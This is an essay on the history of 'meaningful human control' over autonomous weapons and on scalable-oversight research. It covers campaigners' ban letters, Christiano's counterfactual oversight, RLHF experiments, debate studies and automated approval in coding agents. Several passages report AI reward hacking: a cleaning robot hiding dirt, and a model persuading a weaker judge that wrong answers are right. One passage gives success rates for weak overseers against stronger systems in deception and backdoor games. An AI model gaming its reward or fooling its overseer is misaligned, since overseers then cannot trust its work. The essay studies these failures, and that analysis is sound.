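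According to Kumar, most "smart" weapons scored high on self-mobility and self-direction, but few, if any, were capable of self-determination. Roff saw the trend more in communications and target identification than in hardware. Armed forces wanted systems that could learn, change plans after launch and take on vaguer tasks, which would require more self-determination.

The finding that existing weapons move and aim by themselves far more than they set goals is plausible, but how far it holds beyond the sample is uncertain. Israel was not among the five exporting countries, so the selection rule seems to exclude the Harpy, one of the few weapons that diplomats were already discussing. Public sources also reveal little about classified capabilities. Still, the finding gave the diplomats something more concrete to discuss than fictional robots like the Terminator.

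### What came of the project

In December 2016 Roff published a second paper, on meaningful human control and the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment. According to Article 36's summary, the paper found weapons that can learn unacceptable because commanders would find it very difficult to know their likely effects. This conclusion is pessimistic when read alongside the database, because Roff expected armed forces to want more learning in weapons, which her account of human control ruled out. It is also the project's clearest instruction to engineers, although it covers what to leave out of a weapon and not how to build one that people could control.

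Most of the audience was in diplomacy and defence. Roff and Moyes each spoke to the Red Cross's expert meeting in March 2016 and to the CCW in April, and Roff addressed a British defence ministry forum on weapons reviews in October. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots posted the framework on its website, with the dataset as a spreadsheet. The Canadian defence department gave Roff another $25,000 for work under nearly the same title. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also seems to have thought that the debate needed an inventory. In November 2017 its *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* presented a separate dataset, with sections on air defences, systems that protect vehicles, robotic sentries, guided munitions and loitering weapons.

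Computer scientists had less of this work to draw on. The CV that Roff (2018) gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, lists articles on autonomous weapons in law, ethics and politics journals, but none in a computer science journal. An article on the data was still in progress more than two years after the database went online. Roff herself moved closer to AI research. She spent 2017 and 2018 on the ethics team at DeepMind, then joined the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. DeepMind also funded one of her projects, on giving AI practical wisdom.

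Roff later returned to the framework in an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. She describes human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war, and says that a weapon that doesn't fit the rules of those structures is impermissible. This is a reasonable reading of the three layers, but it also means that humans must control something much larger than an attack, and harder to test.

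### Two related grants and a review of the round

Two other projects in the 2015 round dealt with related subjects. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, was recommended for $180,000 to hold workshops on the control of autonomous machines, with weapons as one example alongside driverless cars and service robots. The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* reports that the project held three workshops and presented its recommendations at two public events. Hastings, a bioethics institute, considered it the first project to deal with safety procedures, engineering, law and ethics together. Wallach had started from the observation that researchers in these fields often didn't know about one another's work, which was true of weapons campaigners and computer scientists.

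Peter Asaro's project was about who is liable when an autonomous system does something its makers and owners couldn't predict, since the system itself can't be a defendant. His examples were shopping assistants and self-driving cars, not weapons, but the same problem would arise for Roff and Moyes's fourth element. Asaro planned a book that would separate causal, legal and moral agency and recommend policy. If he was right that current law struggles with such cases, treating a weapon as a tool may settle who used it but not how much that person is to blame.

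Open Philanthropy, which had contributed $1,186,000 to the round, reviewed it after the projects had run for a year and a half. It considered four projects especially likely to help the field of AI safety grow, and nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself. It was less enthusiastic about six projects on policy and strategy. Some of these would probably have gone ahead without the round, and Open Philanthropy thought it probably would not have wanted to fund them directly. It had low confidence in this judgment because it had not evaluated the projects in depth.

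The review doesn't name the six projects. Roff's fits the description, but so do several others, including Asaro's and a study of tax policy in an automated economy. The reviewers also had close ties to what they were reviewing. Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the research priorities, had helped run the round before joining Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff read the review before publication.

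The reviewers' goals for the funding matter more here than their opinion of any one project. Open Philanthropy saw its contribution mainly as a way to build AI safety as a research field, and had become more worried about researchers relabelling their existing work instead of trying to solve open problems in AI control or reliability. By that standard, a briefing paper for diplomats would count for little, even if every delegation in Geneva adopted it.

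## The July 2015 open letter for a weapons ban

On 28 July 2015, four weeks after approving the grants, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking governments to ban some autonomous weapons. Stuart Russell, who had co-written the research priorities, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, announced it at a major AI conference in Buenos Aires. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported that over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed, along with 11,000 other people. Russell later put the number of researchers at 4,667.

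Many signatories were from outside AI safety research. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* noted that Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio both signed, although they had told the magazine that general warnings about dangerous AI were largely irrelevant and harmed their field.

The UN talks prompted the letter. Russell had addressed the CCW meeting in April 2015. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he recalls that the American and British delegations disliked what he said. He and his allies decided they would need more than PowerPoint presentations. Walsh hoped the letter would "help move the UN talks along", according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM (2015).

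The phrase "meaningful human control" appears only in the last sentence of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which calls for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The letter does not define the phrase or mention individual attacks, which Article 36 had made central.

### Where the ban would begin

The demand can be read in two ways. The words "beyond meaningful human control" may simply describe autonomous weapons, which the signatories defined in the usual way, and the ban would then cover every offensive one. Or the words may limit the ban to offensive autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control. A radar-hunting drone confined to two kilometres and ten minutes, over a site its commander has just seen, would be banned on the first reading and perhaps allowed on the second.

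Most supporters seem to have preferred the first reading. *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a campaigner's essay in Scientific American, describes the ban's target as offensive autonomous weapons, "which could target and fire weapons without meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch (2018), speaking for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots at the CCW, called a ban and a requirement for meaningful human control "two sides of the same coin", as long as the control was "truly meaningful".

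The word "offensive" narrows the ban. Welsh (2015), in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, noticed that the ban spared the Patriot and the Phalanx, and suspected that campaigners had given up on banning weapons that NATO and other states had spent billions on. Russell later explained the exemption by saying that missile defences are autonomous but not lethal, because they target missiles, not people. But the Patriot killed three aircrew in 2003, so the exemption covers a weapon involved in one of the best-documented failures of human control. Popular Science described another gap, in which a swarm of drones built only to destroy other drones might find its targets above a crowd and explode there.

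Dakota Digital Academy's later *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* accused campaigners of retreating from a total ban to a ban on offensive weapons, and then to only a requirement for meaningful human control. That order is doubtful, because Article 36 was already asking for human control in 2013 and the 2015 demand contained both limits.

### Cheap weapons and a tarnished field

The signatories thought that armed forces could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades". If one major power pushed ahead with them, an arms race would be almost inevitable. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they would become cheap enough to mass-produce and would be "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". They would reach the black market, and then terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill a particular ethnic group. The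 signatories mentioned that robots might spare soldiers' lives and might also make governments readier to go to war, but considered the arms race the key question.

They also had a professional motive. Most AI researchers don't want to build weapons, they wrote, or to have others "tarnish their field by doing so", because a public backlash could deprive society of the benefits of AI. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons.

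Almost all the harms in this argument are cases of misuse, in which the weapon does what the terrorist or warlord wants. The signatories didn't discuss mistaken targets, hacking or machines that resist being switched off, which would be failures of control. The arms race fits neither category well, since it could happen without anyone wanting it.

They didn't explain why they asked for human control, but Russell's essay suggests a reason. He imagines a shipping container with a million small armed quadcopters, which one person could launch together because none of them needs a supervisor. If a person had to approve each strike, the available human labour would limit the scale of an attack. At three minutes a strike, a million strikes would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. At 20 seconds it would take almost three years, and at one second about seven weeks.

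This protection depends on how many willing people the attacker has and how long each approval takes, and hardly at all on how good their judgment is. A dictator's officers might know exactly whom they were killing and still approve every strike, so studies of automation bias would help little against them.

At least one signatory, George Dvorsky, did have loss of control in mind. In his Gizmodo article *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, he called the words "beyond meaningful human control" decisive. He pictured wars in which AI systems more intelligent than people would try to outwit one another, too fast for anyone to follow. This scenario is closer to the long-term part of the research priorities than to anything else in the letter, and it shows how broadly the undefined phrase could be read.

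### Would better robots save lives?

Evan Ackerman, robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, published a reply the next day. He considered a ban futile because companies would keep improving quadcopters for deliveries, and armies could use the improvements too (Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* quotes this passage). He thought the better question was whether armed robots could cause fewer casualties than armed humans. Rules of engagement depend on whether a target has a weapon, is pointing it at you or has fired it, and he argued that sensors can detect all of these. He compared the robots to self-driving cars, saying you should let a car drive if it is even 5 per cent more likely to keep you safe than your own driving.

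The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the strongest version of this argument in IEEE Spectrum's *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. He argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its designers can make it hold fire when it is unsure of a target, where a soldier may shoot out of fear. It would not act out of revenge, and it could report war crimes by the humans beside it. Arkin admitted that recognising targets, and people who are surrendering or wounded, remained a profound technical challenge. But he thought that if robots eventually followed the law of war better than soldiers do, there might be a moral duty to use them. He considered a ban premature, though he did not oppose one in principle, and suggested that campaigners ask for a moratorium instead.

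Russell, Tegmark and Walsh wrote a joint response to Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer who had called the proposal "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark announced it in *Wallace defends AI weapons* (2015). In *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, published in The Conversation, Walsh also argued against the philosopher Jai Galliott, a former supporter of the campaign who had changed his mind.

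The best answer to Arkin is in Russell's 2022 essay. Russell argues that the claim that accurate robots save civilians assumes armies will use them much as they use remotely piloted drones. Armies might instead use them more often and against different targets, and other groups might use them too. As an invented example, suppose that piloted drones kill 10 civilians in every 100 strikes. An autonomous drone that halves this rate, but is so cheap that an army carries out 500 strikes, kills 25. Arkin could be right that each strike would kill fewer civilians, and the war could still kill more. Russell considers the emphasis on accuracy "misguided" on both sides, including in the campaigners' early warnings that robots would hit children with toy guns.

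Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, criticized the letter almost line by line. They found it implausible that only major powers could start the race and that the weapons would also be as cheap as Kalashnikovs. This objection seems weak, because software can be expensive to write and almost free to copy, and they conceded that some weapons might be easier to replicate once the technology existed. They were more convincing on history, pointing out that chemists did build chemical weapons in the First World War and that public horror at the results led to the ban. They also doubted that autonomous weapons were only years away, but Russell cites a 2021 UN report according to which Turkish Kargu drones had autonomously hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020.

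### What a ban does to research

Sean Welsh, who had noticed the exemption for defensive weapons, refused to sign because he thought the letter told researchers to avoid the subject. He wanted them to study the risks of automation, "recognise the failures of 'meaningful human control'", and run experiments on which to base policy. Ganascia and colleagues also recommended studying which functions of a weapon are automated, and how a machine and its operator share control as a mission goes on.

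A ban gives researchers little reason to do this. If a whole class of weapons is illegal, nobody needs to know whether its operators catch 12 or 80 per cent of wrong targets. Worse, from a campaigner's point of view, a team that raised the figure from 12 to 80 would give governments a reason to keep the weapon. Campaigners would fear conclusions like Arkin's, that there is a moral duty to use better robots.

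The claim that signatories avoided research on control for this reason is an inference, and none of the supporters quoted here said so. Russell came closest when he worried that a partial ban covering only small weapons would lead people to accept that machines may decide whom to kill, whereas a total ban would preserve the stigma. But he was talking about a treaty, not about experiments. A simpler explanation is that most signatories worked on other things and had no interest in weapons.

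Supporters of a ban denied that they were against research. HuffPost's *Killer Robot Remix*, which predates the letter, said that roboticists who wanted a ban "aren't shutting down research" and were using their technical knowledge to help write policy. In Breaking Defense's *Should We Ban Killer Robots* (2019), Russell even argued that a ban would make it easier for computer scientists to work with the Pentagon on other military AI, just as the Biological Weapons Convention let biologists develop defences against germ warfare without fear that someone would turn their work to offence. This would probably increase research on military AI in general, but not necessarily research on how well people control weapons.

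Nobody can enforce a ban without knowing what it covers. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, treats a clear understanding of that scope as a prerequisite for restraint. At a UK Parliament hearing where Russell testified, a witness warned that if "autonomous" implied human-level intelligence, a ban on autonomous weapons would apply to nothing. Heather Roff, who had just received her grant to study meaningful human control, told Popular Science that everybody liked the sound of the phrase, "but what does it mean?" Her project was meant to help define what a ban would prohibit.

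Whether banning weapons and measuring human control are separate aims depends on which reading of the letter's last sentence a treaty adopts. If the treaty spared weapons under meaningful human control, manufacturers would have to show that their operators had it, and inspectors would need a test. Manufacturers could compete to pass that test, as brake makers do when the law sets a stopping distance. If the treaty banned every offensive autonomous weapon, inspectors would need to know only whether a weapon can attack without a person, and wouldn't have to assess the quality of that person's decisions. Most supporters seem to have wanted the second kind of treaty, which gives engineers much less to measure.

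Campaigners did sometimes describe human control as a matter of degree. In another statement to the CCW in the same week of April 2018, Human Rights Watch (2018) called for a ban on weapons that fell below an "acceptable level" of human control. It asked states to supply treaty text setting out the principles of meaningful human control, but they would still have needed a test for whether a weapon met that level.

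The most testable limit in Russell's account is based on weight and explosive payload rather than human control. In late 2019, Max Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered setting a minimum for both. The model was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Inspectors could use scales to check compliance. Russell thought such a rule would be better than nothing. It would rule out swarms of tiny drones but leave states free to build autonomous tanks and submarines, with or without anyone in control.

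### The 2018 pledge

When Human Rights Watch first asked Russell to support the campaign, in 2013, he suggested starting with a professional code that would forbid computer scientists to design algorithms that can decide to kill people. On 18 July 2018, Tegmark announced a similar pledge in Stockholm, at a conference in the same series as the one where the letter had been presented. Over 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed the pledge, including Google DeepMind, according to Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*.

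The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) calls for laws against lethal autonomous weapons, and its signatories promise meanwhile to "neither participate in nor support" their development, manufacture, trade or use. The pledge drops the phrase "meaningful human control" and says instead that nobody should delegate the decision to take a human life to a machine. Conn's announcement defines the weapons as ones that can kill without a person "in-the-loop" who makes the final decision. This requirement is easier to check than meaningful human control, but also easier to satisfy. The operator with the lamp would satisfy it, so that weapon would arguably fall outside the pledge.

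Some signatories left room for research. *About the LAWS Pledge* (Conn, 2018) quotes an anonymous signatory who wanted armed forces to hold back until people deeply understood how AI fails, which implies that someone should study those failures. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the off-switch game, also signed. Her work concerned robots in general, so the pledge didn't restrict it. A signatory would have found it harder to test whether the operators of an armed drone catch its mistakes, because the pledge doesn't make clear whether such a test would count as supporting the weapon's development.

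## Paul Christiano's grant on human oversight

In its 2015 round, the Future of Life Institute recommended $50,000 for a project by Paul Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, a little over a third of the amount it recommended for Heather Roff. Both proposals mentioned meaningful human control. Roff wanted to find out what it was, while Christiano took its meaning for granted and worried about its cost.

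Christiano's reasoning appears on the Future of Life Institute's web page for the grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). An autonomous system may be dangerous if it pursues an incorrect or incomplete goal. Meaningful human control can prevent this by ensuring that "each decision ultimately reflects the desires of a human operator", while the AI supplies only skills and advice. But as AI becomes more capable, such control becomes more expensive and limits the system more. Christiano proposed an intermediate approach, in which the system does what its operator would have done if asked.

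Christiano's idea of control is weaker than Article 36's. Article 36 wanted an informed person to start each attack and answer for it, whereas Christiano asked only that decisions match what the operator wants. His proposal depends on that difference, because an accurate prediction of the operator's wishes is nearly as good as asking if decisions only have to match those wishes, but it can't replace the operator if a person has to decide.

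### Acting on a predicted judgment

Christiano described the mechanism in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on the website Arbital. He started from the usual three arrangements (a person in the loop, a person on the loop, or nobody) and added a fourth. For each decision, the system goes through these steps:

1. It predicts what the overseer would say about the decision after considering it properly.
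2. It acts on the prediction as if the overseer had really said it.
3. With a small probability, it also puts the case to the real overseer, along with the relevant context. The answer can arrive long after the action.
4. It uses the answer as training data, so that its later predictions improve.

The loop is "counterfactual" because the system usually acts on what a person would have said, not on anything that person did say.

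The real consultations have to be chosen at random. Developers normally label some examples, train a system on them and then deploy it. The system may fail later because the world has changed, or because it relied on a coincidence in the examples. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, also on Arbital, Christiano proposed choosing cases for review only after the system has decided them. If the system can't distinguish the cases a person will review, it can't behave well only in those, and they are a fair sample of the rest. He called this a formal guarantee. Random review works for common mistakes, but a small sample will probably miss an error that occurs once in a million decisions.

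A counterfactual loop lets a person spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds, and one person can oversee a warehouse full of machines. Christiano also imagined a "democracy-in-the-loop", with a whole electorate as the overseer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, whereas a system in a counterfactual loop would have tried to predict the judgment of someone who had studied the track all afternoon.

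Christiano named two problems for the project to solve. The system might predict the operator's opinion wrongly and do harm. Also, some tasks are too complex for the operator to judge unaided, and for these even a perfect prediction of the operator's opinion would be of little use.

He also suggested a test of whether the AI's predictions are good enough. Researchers would record a decision and its context, have people deliberate over it at length, and see whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicts the conclusion they reach. He thought that if the AI does better, the objection to automated decisions becomes "substantially weaker".

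### The cost of a day's decisions

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs one minute to review each. (These figures are invented.) Reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, which is a day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Reviewing a random 1 per cent would take 1.7 hours, but if the system mispredicts its overseer's judgment 0.5 per cent of the time, about 50 of the 9,900 unreviewed decisions will be mistakes.

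Whether 50 mistakes are too many depends partly on the alternative. If 21 people working at a minute per decision got 2 per cent wrong, they would make 200 mistakes. The overseer could also use the time saved to review more carefully. Spending half an hour on each of the 100 sampled decisions would take 50 hours, less than a third of the time needed to review every decision for a minute. The system would then learn to predict the overseer's half-hour judgments, and its prediction errors would add to any mistakes the overseer still made.

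Reviewers also have to be able to tell from the sample when something is going wrong. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent, 100 reviews a day will catch one mistake every two days on average. If the rate doubled, the reviewers would need about two weeks to be reasonably sure of it, by which time the system would have made about 1,400 mistakes.

Christiano's own example used a much lower consultation rate of 0.001 per cent. At 10,000 decisions a day, that is one consultation every ten days, and a reviewer would see a mistake about once every five and a half years. He expected many similar machines to share their data, so a thousand of them would again produce 100 reviews a day. He also thought a sophisticated AI could learn a lot about its overseer from other sources. Someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need to see a box dropped to know the speaker would object.

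None of this prevents an individual mistake. If the answer comes after the action, sampling corrects future behaviour but not the mistakes it finds. That may be acceptable for a system that orders office supplies, since someone can send them back, but nobody can reverse an air strike.

### A cleaning robot and the scope of accidents

In 2016 Christiano and five colleagues at Google Brain, Stanford and OpenAI presented a version of the idea to machine learning researchers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper described five problems that they considered ready for experiments. One was scalable oversight, which means getting a system to behave well when people can check only a little of what it does. The paper acknowledged the Future of Life Institute's support for Christiano.

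Amodei and colleagues wrote only about accidents, by which they meant unintended harm from badly designed AI systems. They thought debates about superintelligent machines had become speculative and imprecise, and that practical problems with current methods were a better place to start. They supported work on security, fairness and policy but left it to others. Everything the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons had asked for was therefore outside the paper's scope, though they cited the letter twice, once for the military implications of AI and once next to a one-line question about how to prevent people from using machine learning to attack others.

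Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its designers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after examining the office for a few hours. Nobody has time for that in every training run, so the designers use a quicker signal, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the mess under a rug.

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Amodei and colleagues proposed a variant in which the system sees its reward in only a small share of cases, but testers score it on all of them. The system has to work out which easily obtained signals predict the reward, and when they stop doing so. Their proposal draws heavily on an essay from Christiano's blog and keeps the core of the counterfactual loop, which is to judge a few cases carefully and predict the judgment for the rest. As a simple first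 experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested showing a system its reward in a random 10 per cent of attempts at balancing a pole, and seeing whether it learned almost as fast as one that saw every reward.

They also considered having a person approve risky actions while a system is still learning. But the agent might try too many things, or act too fast, for anyone to judge. It would also need to recognise which actions were risky enough to ask about, and have something safe to do while it waited. The lack of a safe way to wait is also a familiar problem for crews defending a ship against missiles.

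By the following year, the Future of Life Institute had put its two grants in different categories. Its *2016 Annual Report* (2017) lists Christiano's work on how to "supervise increasingly powerful AIs" among the technical projects. The report adds that the grants "aren't limited to technical research" and gives Roff's study of meaningful human control as one example. Christiano's own summary had also used the phrase "meaningful human control", but the report used it to describe the non-technical work.

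### Nine hundred choices for a backflip

Large-scale experiments followed in 2017. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs without showing them a score. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A second program, the reward predictor, learned to anticipate these choices, and the agent practised against the predictor's scores. If the predictor gives clip A a total of *A* points and clip B a total of *B*, the chance that the person prefers A is

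*P* = e<sup>*A*</sup> / (e<sup>*A*</sup> + e<sup>*B*</sup>)

If A scores 3 points and the other option scores 1, for example, the predictor gives an 88 per cent chance that the person will choose A. Each real choice then shifts the scores towards the option the person preferred. The researchers also allowed for a 10 per cent chance that the person had answered at random.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a lot in most of them and matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning in some, but they never got past the first level of Qbert. The method could also teach behaviors for which nobody had a score, such as backflips, which a one-legged robot learned from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

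The feedback covered less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. Most of it came from contractors, who read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then took three to five seconds per comparison. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also showed why the overseer has to stay involved. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

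These experiments meet all four conditions for a technical problem. The object of control is an agent's behaviour in a stated task, and the game's hidden score measures success. Other researchers can reproduce the Pong failure and test rival methods on the same tasks with the same number of comparisons.

The experiments departed from the counterfactual loop in other ways. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and asked people about the clips on which the predictors disagreed most, rather than clips chosen at random. They did this to make better use of the contractors' time, though it made results worse in some tasks. It also meant that the reviewed clips could no longer be assumed to resemble the rest. Finally, the predictors estimated which clip someone would pick within a few seconds, rather than what a person would conclude after hours of thought.

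### Judges, debates and approvals in 2025 and 2026

The meaning of scalable oversight has since shifted from one of Christiano's two problems to the other. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. In 2016 the problem was how to make effective use of limited human oversight. In a 2022 paper by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, it was how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. More reviewers would help with the 2016 problem but not necessarily with the 2022 one.

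The best-studied proposal for the harder problem is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little the judge would have to read. One debater writes out every step of a long computation, the other points to a single step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation built from *s* simple logical operations, the judge needs at most

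log<sub>2</sub>(*s*) + 3

bits of information. A computation with about a million operations requires 23 bits, of which 20 identify the disputed step and three check it. The proof assumes that the question has a computable answer and that the debaters never miss an error. An argument over whether a strike was proportionate doesn't break down into steps like this.

People find debates harder to judge than the theory assumes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic airliners. They then showed them a short debate between two copies of an AI model and asked again. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements. These are the shares of correct answers:

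| Judges and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped people but a single adviser didn't, which is a concern for weapons operators because a targeting aid is a single adviser. Even the judges who read a debate did only slightly better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Carro and colleagues had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the topic, which made the task harder than usual. The study covered 507 human decisions across five experiments, so each figure is based on a fairly small group.

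In much of the recent research, the overseer is an AI model rather than a person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Without an opponent, the stronger model learned to persuade the judge that wrong answers were right. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the task. When a critic attacked each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, closing 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent that the model reached when trained on the real answers. The researchers had to limit the length of the critiques because the judge favoured long ones.

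In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) defined scalable oversight as weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, without mentioning people. They estimated how often oversight would succeed if the stronger system were 400 Elo points ahead. On the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, a player with that lead should score about 91 per cent of the points. The estimated success rates were 51.7 per cent in debates, 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in a game about backdoors hidden in code and 9.4 per cent in war games. The rates were lower for wider gaps.

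*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a leading AI company using these protocols in its products. But two companies have adopted something close to Christiano's simpler idea of predicting a person's approval. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a restricted area and used to ask its user before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that now answers in the user's place, taking into account what the user intended. In a typical set of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed the user's approval. The reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven, and only three of the seven reached a person. If each approval takes a minute, the time a person spends on them falls from 12 hours to three minutes.

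This procedure doesn't include Christiano's random sample. The person sees only cases that the reviewing agent has rejected, so the procedure won't catch anything the agent wrongly approves. OpenAI looks for such errors separately, with artificial test cases.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made a similar change in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the experiment the company published to justify it. Users of its programming agent were approving 97 per cent of requests. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and showed each one a clearly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and an automatic check stopped 89 per cent. People caught about 17 per cent early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

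This comes close to the test Christiano proposed a decade earlier, with "clearly dangerous" in place of the result of long deliberation, and the machine did much better than the human testers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Still, the testers' result is about what one would expect from research on automation bias. If they rejected harmless commands as often as ordinary users reject requests, about 3 per cent of the time, the gap between their rejection rates for dangerous and harmless commands is 11 points, close to the 8 points for the imaginary officer who approved strikes with 20 seconds and a map.

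### Who the overseer is

As the work became more measurable, it lost much of what had made the subject important to campaigners. Article 36 cared about commanders' judgment because the law of war requires commanders to exercise it. Christiano's contractors had no such duty, and their choices mattered only for training.

In civilian law, too, checking a machine's decisions is separate from being responsible for them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who has to review 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. Under European data protection law, the organisation that uses the agent remains responsible, whatever the reviewer approves. The reviewer may still become what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had neither the power nor the information to prevent. No court has yet divided responsibility between such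 a reviewer and the organisation. Responsibility is even less clear when a weapon acts on a prediction that its commander would approve a strike, because a commander who would have refused was never asked.

Using more AI to monitor the AI doesn't solve this problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that even a single AI agent already acts too fast and too often for the legally responsible person to keep up. An AI monitor can fail in the same ways as the system it monitors, and it can notice a problem without preventing it.

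The people affected by a decision have also largely disappeared. In *Concrete Problems*, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it may occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. The phone's owner can help the robot understand its task, but the measure of success is the user's happiness, and the owner's interests do not count separately. With a weapon, the person in the owner's position is a patient in the clinic beside the radar, and nobody will consult that patient.

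An army also has many potential overseers. A pilot, a battalion commander and a military lawyer may disagree about a strike, and the chain of command determines whose view prevails. Christiano's answer was that any person or group could be the overseer, which keeps the method general but leaves the choice to whoever sets it up. In the 2017 experiments, inconsistency between contractors may have been one reason human feedback sometimes worked less well than simulated feedback. That inconsistency was noise to be reduced, but a lawyer's disagreement with a pilot may prevent a crime.

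*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI, counts someone as an overseer only if they are systematically prepared to monitor a system and in a position to intervene. This excludes someone who clicks "approve" without thinking. It also seems to exclude the contractors who compared video clips and a person who reviews 1 per cent of decisions the following week.

### One problem or two

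There is a good case that scalable oversight partly solves the campaigners' problem. Both groups saw that a person can be present without having control, and that judgment takes time and information. The operator with the lamp has neither, while Christiano's overseer can have plenty of both. If the weapon that hunted a radar parked beside a clinic could detect the clinic and accurately predict what its commander would say, it would break off the attack. The patients would then be safer than under a real commander who had seen only the previous evening's intelligence.

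In a digression on weapons, Christiano concluded that if an AI passed his test, having a person in the counterfactual loop would be a legitimate answer to the most common human rights concerns about autonomous weapons.

The argument that the two problems are different starts from a hypothetical in which the research succeeds completely and the weapon predicts its commander perfectly. Christiano's project would then be finished, but Article 36's demand would be no closer to being met, because nobody would have judged the attack or started it. Article 36 held that the law depends on people who could choose otherwise.

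The argument that the two problems are the same seems stronger for accidents. A campaigner who wants fewer buses mistaken for tanks should welcome a method that catches 89 per cent of errors where people catch 14, provided it works as well on targets as on computer commands. But Christiano worried more that autonomous weapons might make killing much cheaper and less risky for the attacker, a danger Stuart Russell also feared. Slow human approval protects against that danger, and sampling removes most of the protection. Reviewing a 1 per cent sample of a million drone strikes would cut the approval time from 50,000 hours to 500, about three months' work for one person, and the review could take place after the strikes were over.

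## The Delft theory and its tests in driving automation

Paul Christiano asked only that an AI system's decisions match what its overseer wants, while Article 36 also wanted someone to answer for them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to combine both demands in one theory. They argued that policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what "meaningful human control" meant, and so couldn't derive laws or design rules from it. They proposed two conditions, tracking and tracing, as design requirements for any autonomous system.

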